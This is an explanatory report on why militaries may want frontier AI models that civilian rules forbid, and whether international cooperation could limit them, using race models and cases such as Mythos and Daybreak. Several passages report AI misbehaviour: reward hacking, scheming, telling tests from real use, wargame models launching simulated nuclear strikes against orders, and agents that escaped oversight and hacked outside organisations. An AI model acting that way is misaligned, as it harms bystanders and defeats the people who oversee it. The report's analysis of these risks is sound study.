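# Military incentives to build dangerous AI models, and whether international cooperation can limit them

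## What is a non-civilian AI model, and what makes one dangerous?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the best of its time. One such model can write software, answer questions in science and law, summarise documents and, given suitable tools, carry out computer tasks with little supervision. Private companies build most frontier models, and the rules governments have begun to write for advanced AI apply to those companies. Armed forces and intelligence services want the same technology, but they work in secret and many AI laws exempt them. A state can therefore have a model that its own law would stop a company from selling, and other states have few ways to find out or object.

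Studies of AI governance often exclude military use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls it an important part of AI safety governance but leaves it out of scope. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also excludes defence, because states often don't publish their rules for military AI and outsiders can't tell whether unpublished rules exist. The paper's clearest example of a legal exemption is the EU's AI Act, which does not cover systems placed on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

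### Civilian AI and the case for governing it first

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) provides the usual definition. It counts all AI as civilian except AI "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as military or intelligence work. The definition depends on who builds the system and for what purpose, not on how capable or risky the system is.

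The distinction between civilian and non-civilian AI was drawn as part of a proposal for an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would cover only the civilian side. The IAIO would certify states, and each state would license its own developers. To certify a state, the IAIO would check that its rules met an agreed minimum and that it could enforce them. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. Civil aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how each state oversees its airlines, and the US aviation regulator can bar the airlines of a state whose oversight falls short.

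Trager and colleagues gave three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, companies lead the field. In 2022 industry produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models, and US firms invested about $47 billion in AI, against an estimated $3 billion from the US government. Second, civilian regulation has working precedents in aviation, shipping and finance, and the leading AI states were already discussing domestic rules that an international body could build on. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, and they did not want civilian rules to wait for it. In a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack add only that they expect military and intelligence systems to need a distinct regulatory approach.

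Trager and colleagues point out that militaries control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that competition between militaries can become much more severe than competition between firms. They hoped that civilian rules would reach militaries indirectly, because most military technology rests on civilian technology and supply chains. Whether they would depends on what militaries do with the civilian models they obtain, which depends on how hard those models are to change.

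### How a model is trained, and what it costs to change one

A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs come closer to what the developer wants. For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model. They are stored in a digital file, and anyone who has it can copy the model, run it and train it further.

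The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In post-training, developers may train it on chosen examples from one field, such as radiology, or use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. At this stage they also teach the model to refuse harmful requests. They can then add filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs, and rules on who gets access. Refusal training, filters and access rules together make up the model's safeguards.

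Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Trager and colleagues suggested, as an example of a legal threshold, requiring developers to get a licence to train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published figures that allow a rough comparison of the two stages. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) cites reported figures of 2.8 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) and $5.6 million for training DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute at about 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek then used the V3 base model to make R1, a model that works through problems step by step. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the main post-training runs used 512 chips for about 198 hours and then about 80 hours, and preparing the training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours.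 The total is roughly 147,000 GPU-hours, about a twentieth of what V3 needed.

A twentieth is probably too low as a general figure, since it leaves out the trial runs. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model with unusually full cost records, describes running each stage of post-training several times to find good settings. Post-training took about nine days, and the paper calls its share of the chip time non-trivial, though pre-training still took most of it. Companies have also put more effort into post-training since then, so the gap between the two may have narrowed at the frontier. But whoever starts from a finished model also avoids repeating the data collection, research and failed experiments that went into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

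### Three routes to a non-civilian model

A non-civilian model is one that a state, or a company under its authority, builds or further trains for military or intelligence use. A military can obtain a frontier model in three ways, only two of which clearly fit this definition.

The simplest option for a military is to run a commercial model unchanged on a secret network. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models from major providers are already used in classified US settings, including to analyse targets in Iran. Such a model can read a secret document that an analyst gives it, but its weights do not change. This case is borderline. The model is civilian on the main definition, because a company built it for general sale. But Trager and colleagues also say that the civilian–military distinction rests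 on the "application context", and choosing targets is clearly a military application.

The second route is to modify a commercial model by post-training it on secret data or loosening its safeguards. The same article, citing a US defence official, describes a Pentagon plan to combine a copy of a company's model with classified data in an accredited data centre. The model's weights would then hold traces of surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, so it would differ from the version on public sale. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would get access only in rare cases and with security clearance. Officials intended to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that US officials were describing early deployments of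 "military-tuned" frontier models by September 2026.

A state may not need the company's help, because some developers publish their models' weights, which nobody can recall after release. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. A government agency can retrain and run them on a network with no outside connection, without any relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate. OpenAI knew that others could remove the safeguards, and before release it made versions that did not refuse requests so it could see what an attacker might achieve.

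Finally, the state can train its own model from scratch. It then controls the data, the safeguards and who knows the model exists, and no vendor can object. But it must also supply the chips, data and skilled people itself. The people may be the hardest to get, since most of the relevant experts work at a small number of private organisations. Distillation can reduce the resources needed. In this technique, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and researchers have obtained highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples. It can work even when the teacher's weights are secret. Because it needs an existing teacher, though, distillation helps a state catch up but does not directly advance the frontier.

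The difference between the routes matters for any attempt at limits. A rule with a compute threshold would apply to a state that trains its own frontier model, but it could easily miss a state that takes the cheaper route of retraining someone else's.

### Four meanings of "dangerous"

A military model can be dangerous because it does exactly what its user asks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Small changes can bring out such a capability. Trager and colleagues cite work by Urbina and others in which a slightly modified drug-discovery system produced unexpectedly dangerous results. Destructive capability is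 a liability for a company, but it may be the purpose of an armed force's project. The technology alone does not distinguish the two, since searching for software flaws is the same process whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them.

A model can also be dangerous because it fails unpredictably, which harms the people who rely on it as well as others. General-purpose models still fabricate information and write faulty code. The techniques available at the end of 2025 made such failures rarer, but not rare enough for many high-stakes uses. A model's performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict its performance afterwards. War probably widens the gap between the two, because the conditions are unfamiliar and an opponent is trying to make the model fail.

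A model may also perform competently while pursuing something other than its instructions. One cause is reward hacking, in which training pushes a model towards whatever earns a high score, including exploiting flaws in the scoring. DeepSeek's researchers saw this happen when they used a second model to score R1's answers for helpfulness. Scheming, in which a model conceals that its aims differ from those of its developers, is more worrying. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, treats it as a national security threat. The memorandum recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies test for scheming under two of their existing principles, reliability and governability (roughly, whether people can notice and stop unintended behaviour). Experts disagree about how near the extreme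 case is, in which nobody can regain control of a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not pose such a risk. It added that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable.

The remaining danger is how rivals react to a model, even one with no faults. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that general-purpose models make it unusually hard for states to judge each other's intentions. The same chips can be used for climate simulation or war planning. A medical diagnosis model can be adapted to sort battlefield casualties, and a customer-service model to analyse intelligence. A rival that cannot tell these uses apart may assume the worst and build up its own forces, or act early in a crisis. This is a form of the security dilemma,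 in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Hickey's argument is theoretical, and he does not point to a case in which a model set off an escalation. But it would apply even to a weak model or one that does not exist, since a rumour could be enough to alarm a rival.

These dangers give a government different reasons to cooperate. A military has its own interest in avoiding a model that breaks down or ignores orders, so it might welcome shared research on the problem. It has no such interest in giving up a capability that works as intended and harms only its enemies. Reducing alarm among rivals requires information about what each side is building, which secret programmes are meant to withhold.

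### Models and autonomous weapons

Much of the public debate on military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which overlap with dangerous models less than one might expect. States have not agreed on a definition of these weapons. *What are LAWS?*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes autonomy as the ability to function without human direction or input, and notes that it does not require AI. A landmine, for example, is autonomous once armed. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until an operator or a sensor finds a target, date from the 1980s.

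An autonomous weapon is a device that applies force and may need only a simple program, whereas a frontier model has general capabilities and may never be connected to a weapon. It could search for flaws in a rival's power grid, design a pathogen or advise a commander, with a human approving every step. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover any of these uses.

### Kinds of cooperative framework

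States could try to limit dangerous models together in several ways, most of them with a precedent in another field:

- **Declarations of principle:** states announce how they will use military AI, usually with no means of checking.
- **Certification:** a body such as the proposed IAIO judges each state's rules, and other states restrict trade with those that fail.
- **Inspection:** an international agency examines sites and reports violations, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.
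- **Export controls:** suppliers agree not to sell chips or other inputs to certain buyers.
- **Clubs:** a few aligned states set common rules among themselves, which is quicker but carries less weight with outsiders.
- **Technology-sharing bargains:** a leader shares some advances, and a laggard gives up a dangerous line of work in return.
- **Joint projects:** several states own and govern one development programme, somewhat as European states run the CERN physics laboratory.

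Any agreement that sets a real limit needs verification, a way for the parties to check that the others are complying. It also has to withstand breakout, in which a state leaves or breaks the agreement and races to the forbidden capability before the others can respond.

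## Why would a military want a model that civilian rules forbid?

Whether a state would keep an agreement to limit dangerous models depends partly on what it would have to give up. Rivals create some of the pressure to build these models, but a government with no rival close behind it would still have reasons to want them. "Civilian rules" here means company policies as well as laws, because in 2026 developers themselves set many of the limits on the most capable models.

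### The capability that companies restrict

The best-documented case is offensive cyber skill, the ability to find flaws in computer systems and use them to break in. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, saying the model's offensive skills were too dangerous for wider release. Some observers doubted this explanation, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Anthropic later said its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that it was extending access to around 150 more organisations.

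OpenAI bases users' level of access on their work. Its Daybreak programme gives companies and governments unreleased models for defensive use. OpenAI announced two tiers for approved defenders in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026). CyberScoop describes the first, Daybreak Blue, as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with weaker cyber safeguards than models on general sale. The second, Daybreak Red, offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find and exploit flaws. This model refuses fewer "dual-use" requests, which could serve attack or defence. Some organisations get help only through an approved partner. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, the partner then keeps access to the model, and safeguards can include identity checks, an agreed scope for the tests, logging and human oversight.

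The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured these skills in a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost of a successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An outside attacker would probably do worse, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and a set-up error started them further inside the network than intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the test is no evidence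 that a model could evade a capable security team. Even so, a tool this cheap would interest any agency that breaks into foreign networks.

Axios reported in April 2026 that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic surveillance, was using Mythos Preview. Katz (2026) relays that report in *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning*, adding that it was unclear how the NSA was using the model and that other organisations with access mostly scanned their own systems for flaws. The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there to help adapt it. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, one person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in China and Iran, but it is unclear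 whether it has been used in a live operation. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, so the claim of offensive use rests on unnamed sources.

Officials have openly expressed a general interest in using AI for cyber operations. MeriTalk's *Federal Officials* reports that in May 2026 Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, called Mythos "a watershed moment" that would fundamentally change warfare, and spoke of treating it as an opportunity. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, asked for $5 million in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027 for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026).

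None of this is evidence that a military has built a forbidden model. The NSA reportedly got Mythos from the company that restricted it, so an agency with a willing supplier may only need to be on the approved list. An agency would have more reason to build its own model if its country's companies lag behind or its suppliers refuse.

### When a refusal is a fault

A model usually cannot verify who is using it, so its developer has to decide how readily it should refuse requests. Stricter rules stop more criminals but also block more people with legitimate work. A company serving millions of strangers has reason to accept many wrong refusals, since each one only slightly inconveniences a customer. A military knows its users, and some of its legitimate work consists of causing harm, so the same refusal may make an operation fail.

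Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders had met high refusal rates across frontier models. Defenders' requests can look like an attacker's. A military that used these models to carry out cyberattacks would meet refusals more often, because the filters are meant to stop attacks.

The public evidence of military frustration concerns contracts more than the model's own refusals. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to supply Claude for "all lawful purposes", and according to Katz, some officials still say the company's limits show that it cannot be relied on when the military needs it. The company denies this. It is fairly safe to infer that the same officials would want refusal training loosened in the model itself. That would also create a risk for the military, because a thief who copied the model's weights, or an insider who misused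 it, would get a tool without the usual safeguards.

### Speed and the human check

Cyber Command says in its budget request that it must field AI that can "respond to threats faster than human operators alone can achieve". The Pentagon's plan to connect command across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace has a similar aim. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes AI as central to the part of that plan that turns incoming information into decisions. The plan also covers nuclear command and control.

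The faster a model works, the more human checks seem to slow things down. Suppose analysts need an hour to trace an intrusion and an officer needs ten minutes to approve the response. The approval takes a seventh of the total time. If a model does the tracing in one minute, the approval takes ten of the eleven minutes, and dropping it becomes the obvious way to respond faster. Yet the officer's judgement matters as much as before, and perhaps more, since the model also makes mistakes faster.

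The US Army is deciding how much its AI agents may do without human approval. Its cyber command is training these agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, to run, defend or attack networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, as saying that all such work still has a human in the loop and that his staff decide task by task what an agent may do alone. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, citing DefenseScoop, quotes him as asking, "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" He meant the limits on what agents may do, which he expected to loosen as the agents proved reliable. Another Army official, Brandon Pugh, explained a related project by asking how the Army could respond to thousands of autonomous attacks at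 once. These remarks show that the Army wants speed and plans to reduce human checks gradually, but how far it will go is not settled.

Experiments give some reason for concern about making decisions of war this way. Fujimoto and Benz describe a study by Rivera and others in which five language models played the leaders of nations, while another model worked out the consequences of their actions. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and others found similar behaviour in 12 later models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. Stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and neither study paired them with real officers, who might have caught the worst choices or trusted the model too much.

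### Secrecy, and who bears the harm

A company that releases a flawed model usually hears about it soon, from customers, academics, rivals or the press. When AISI tested the Astra models, it published how many runs succeeded and admitted its own set-up error, so outsiders could discount the result accordingly. They cannot do this with test results for a classified model. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points out that company secrecy hides how a model was made and military classification then hides how it is used.

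Secrecy is an incentive in a limited sense, because an official who approves a poorly tested model faces fewer questions if nobody outside can learn of it. Armed forces do classify such work, but it is an inference that they test less well as a result, and secret testing does happen. In June 2026, a US official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during a deliberate test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Officials can find problems without the public, but they lack someone independent who can embarrass them into fixing those problems.

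Much of the harm from an accident would also fall on people outside the force that caused it. In the summer of 2026, agents belonging to frontier AI companies escaped human oversight and hacked organisations that had no part in the companies' work. A military agent that got loose could do the same, and a targeting error would harm whoever was near the target. Economists call such harm an externality. If an accident would cost the operator $1 million and outsiders $9 million, an operator that counts only its own loss will accept ten times the chance of an accident that it would accept if it counted the full $10 million. Companies bear part of outsiders' losses through lawsuits and lost customers. A secret programme would bear less, because the victims might never learn who was responsible.

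Khlaaf and West offer some support for this idea by citing Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr observed that militaries and autocracies judge risks mainly by the welfare of the institution or regime, while democracies also consider how badly each individual suffers. But no public document shows an armed force accepting a riskier AI model because others would bear the harm, and this incentive has the least direct evidence of those within a state.

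### What pulls the other way

Commanders have to plan around their tools, which is hard when a model is unpredictable. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness called brittleness, in which a model's performance drops sharply when conditions differ from its training, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Each adjustment to improve its test results fits it more closely to Europe, so it may do badly in the tropics even though its training covered them.

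A commander who knew that a weapon was unreliable would reject it or limit where it could be used. The Army, for example, starts its cyber agents in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment where mistakes do little damage), gives them only basic tasks, and has people check their work daily. The US Navy's chief information officer likewise said that commercial models had security vulnerabilities and did not recommend them for operational use. But this restraint works only on failures that commanders notice. Failures that first appear in combat, or that staff miss because they trust the output, will not deter anyone in advance.

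A military's own model could also threaten it. An agent that can break into a well-defended network runs on its owner's network, so it could damage that network first. The flaws that Mythos found in classified US systems suggest that such an agent would find weaknesses to exploit. An enemy might also turn the model against its owner. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial models give attackers more ways into military systems. Attackers can recover some of a model's training data by studying its answers, which is especially serious if the data were secret. The paper concludes that militaries may need to keep their models separate from commercial ones. That might well make them safer from attack, but it would also mean more models built outside civilian rules.

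Suppliers also value control. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that after the escapes of summer 2026, OpenAI trained its next cyber model to be more careful about what the user intended. The company says the model finds exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. If that holds up in use, a military could get more capability and more control from the same product, so it would have less reason to accept an uncontrolled model to get a strong one.

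Cost discourages the most ambitious projects. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while Cyber Command has requested $138 million, which has to cover more than a model. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies also lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos could run on older chips, which reportedly made it the only quick solution for the NSA's classified networks. The chip shortage was never much of an obstacle to retraining an existing model, and it may not last, since the White House has now approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to Congress.

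When a military depends on a company's model, the company has some say over what the military does. The NSA contract that The Decoder describes was to bar the model from processing Americans' data, a limit the government accepted when it had few alternatives. Dependence also gives an agency a reason to want its own model, since it can lose access to a supplier's. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a later model, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The agency's own government caused that loss, but a supplier could cut off access just as abruptly.

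For now, the need for predictability and the fear of losing control seem to outweigh the competing incentives, at least in the Army's public account of its cyber agents. But neither is a reason to avoid a harmful model that follows orders. Cost and dependence mainly affect how a military gets its model, and they favour adapting a commercial one, with whatever limits the supplier can still insist on.

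### Are risk thresholds falling?

Khlaaf and West argue that the push to use AI for national security is lowering safety standards. They start from how engineers treat other dangerous systems. A society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, which is a political question. Starr, for instance, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in ordinary life. Engineers then turn that tolerance into a threshold for a particular system. On one common scale of "safety integrity levels", a protective system at the lowest level may fail up to once in every ten times it is needed, and one at the highest level at most once in 10,000. Finally, the builder makes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the threshold when used for a specific purpose.

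Khlaaf and West say governments skipped the first step for AI, which is to settle through a public process how often a military system may fail. Companies and AI safety organisations have used their own methods instead. They test a model's general abilities, or probe it for harmful answers, and call the result a safety case even though it has no numerical target or defined use. Talk of an arms race with China makes slower methods easier to dismiss. Khlaaf and West's main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to determine how to evaluate models of this kind for defence. It tested general capabilities instead of building on established military safety methods, and was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" that published little about how it would test systems. They conclude that the US could weaken its own forces by rushing to deploy systems that fail or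 that enemies can exploit.

The argument is strongest on method. A score on general tasks is little evidence of whether a model will identify vehicles correctly in fog. The argument is weaker as evidence that standards have fallen, because Khlaaf and West document changes in vocabulary and procedure but do not compare accident rates, or how a particular AI system and an older system were approved. They are also sceptical of claims about what AI can do, and part of that scepticism is now out of date. AISI's cyber tests are capability tests of the kind they distrust, yet they revealed an ability that matters to any defence ministry. Such tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but officials go wrong when they use them in place of a separate test of whether the model is reliable enough for a given task.

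### Can military testing close the gap?

The usual reply is that armed forces have tested dangerous equipment for decades, often more strictly than civilian industry. The US military standard MIL-STD-882 requires programmes to remove hazards where they can, reduce the rest, and apply set thresholds for acceptable risk. Defence testers verify that a system meets its specification, including its safety requirements, and separately validate that it does its job in real conditions without causing unacceptable risk. General AI scores tend to merge the two. Khlaaf and West would accept most of this reply, since they want the Pentagon to apply that tradition to AI, but they dispute that it already does.

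Experts from rival countries have agreed on what such testing should involve. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts worked out over nearly two years of unofficial talks. They include testing in conditions as close as possible to real use and accounting for an enemy who tries to deceive the model. Testers should look for catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command systems, and check for them again whenever a system moves to a new setting. The practices also include paying special attention to language models, publishing parts of the testing process, and being cautious until states have more experience.

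The experts did not speak for their governments, and their list does not show that any armed force follows it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found no binding standards for how states design, validate or deploy military AI, and describe current certification as rooted in conventional weapons. Models also improve quickly. AISI first tested Mythos on a small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and within the year it had models that defeated a hardened one. A two-year test programme would be assessing a model that nobody uses any more, and officials who want the new one will be tempted to shorten the test.

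## Does rivalry make states accept more risk?

Officials who want to shorten the tests on a military model are often thinking about a rival's progress, but they usually know little about it. Satellites can photograph a new data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. A government also cannot easily prove that it has no secret project, because visitors to one site learn nothing about the others.

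A security dilemma can start from suspicion alone. Suppose state A fears that state B is secretly training a model for cyberattacks, and starts its own project as insurance. A hides the project so that B cannot copy or sabotage it. B notices that some of A's leading researchers have stopped publishing, and starts a project as insurance too. A's fear was baseless at first, but each state now has grounds to fear the other and a reason to hurry.

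The United States built the first atomic bomb under similar uncertainty. Its government did not know how far Germany's bomb project had got, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged a delay for more calculations. The calculations showed this to be improbable, but Teller and his colleagues were still worried when the Trinity test went ahead in 1945. Rivalry only partly explains these risks, since the project kept taking unnecessary ones after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

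### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of pressure mathematically. Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses only its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

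A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, a weak team gains little by cutting corners, but if μ is 0.1, the result depends almost entirely on how many precautions each team drops.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

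The calculation is shortest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

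Armstrong and colleagues worked out two more cases. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones take more care. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team would be worse off if it took the risks needed to overtake the leader. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

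The chances of disaster below come from putting μ = 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In this model, lowering enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then make the race safer, because the winner among many teams is likely to be strong, and strong teams take few risks.

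Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own position nor their rivals', because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. At high enmity, as in the table, teams that know about each other are less safe than teams that know only about themselves, since two teams that find they are close will both cut corners. At low enmity, and where skill matters little, knowing about each other can be safer. This complicates the design of an agreement, since an inspection that revealed a close race between bitter rivals could make both less careful.

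### Luck, and rivals who fall behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed it for a race between two states by setting the leader's chance of winning at 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference in score and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and more than 99% of the time if m is 10.

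Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners gains a state little when the outcome depends mostly on luck. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, which sets enmity at 0.9, open knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. When both states can see that one is far ahead, the one behind has little reason to gamble and the leader has little reason to hurry. So the warning that open knowledge raises risk applies mainly to the last stretch of a race, when everyone knows what has to be done and small leads matter.

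The history of the atomic bomb roughly fits this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and US, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the US could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. After that, spending rose steeply and caution declined.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the missile race of the 1950s, which shows how hiding a programme's true size can lead a rival to race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the US would conclude it could not compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the US responded by rushing to build missiles of its own. In 1961 the US learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the US had more than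 1,000. By contrast, most states without nuclear weapons can see how far behind they are, and have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its help with civilian nuclear technology.

The paper also describes two cases of a narrow gap, one public and one hidden. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the US sped up a satellite programme that had not been a priority. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because the researchers chose them to match its predictions. South Africa is also a weak match because it was never close to either superpower in nuclear weapons.

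Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the basic model in a way that bears directly on secret military projects. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing project's tests can also go wrong. When both sides could add to the danger, both took less care, because each state's own caution protected it from only part of the risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state will deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. The answer depends on the state that is behind, the laggard. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it deploys early because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.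 Sharing technology with a laggard could therefore raise or lower the danger.

Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. A state might use a modest system with a 10% risk of disaster because a stronger one would carry a 40% risk. If researchers then cut the stronger system's risk to 20%, the state might decide to use it, doubling the risk it takes even though the technology has become safer. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and expect it when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Sharing safety research is therefore less likely to reduce danger without limits on what states build.

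### One race, two different games

A smaller game shows why the degree of enmity matters so much for cooperation. Its numbers are invented for this report. Two states race to build a powerful military model, and each chooses caution or haste. A cautious winner has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a hasty winner has a 30% chance. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time. Otherwise, the hasty state wins 80% of the time. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's safe win 1 − e.

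A hasty state facing a cautious rival wins with probability 0.8, and its model is then safe with probability 0.7, so it wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The rival wins safely with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. At e = 1, the rival's safe win is worth nothing to the hasty state, whose payoff is therefore 0.56. At e = 0.4, it is worth 0.6, which raises the payoff to 0.56 + 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.668. The other payoffs are calculated in the same way.

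| A state's choice and its rival's | Payoff, e = 1 | Payoff, e = 0.4 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 0.45 | 0.72 | 10% |
| Hasty against a cautious rival | 0.56 | 0.668 | 26% |
| Cautious against a hasty rival | 0.18 | 0.516 | 26% |
| Both hasty | 0.35 | 0.56 | 30% |

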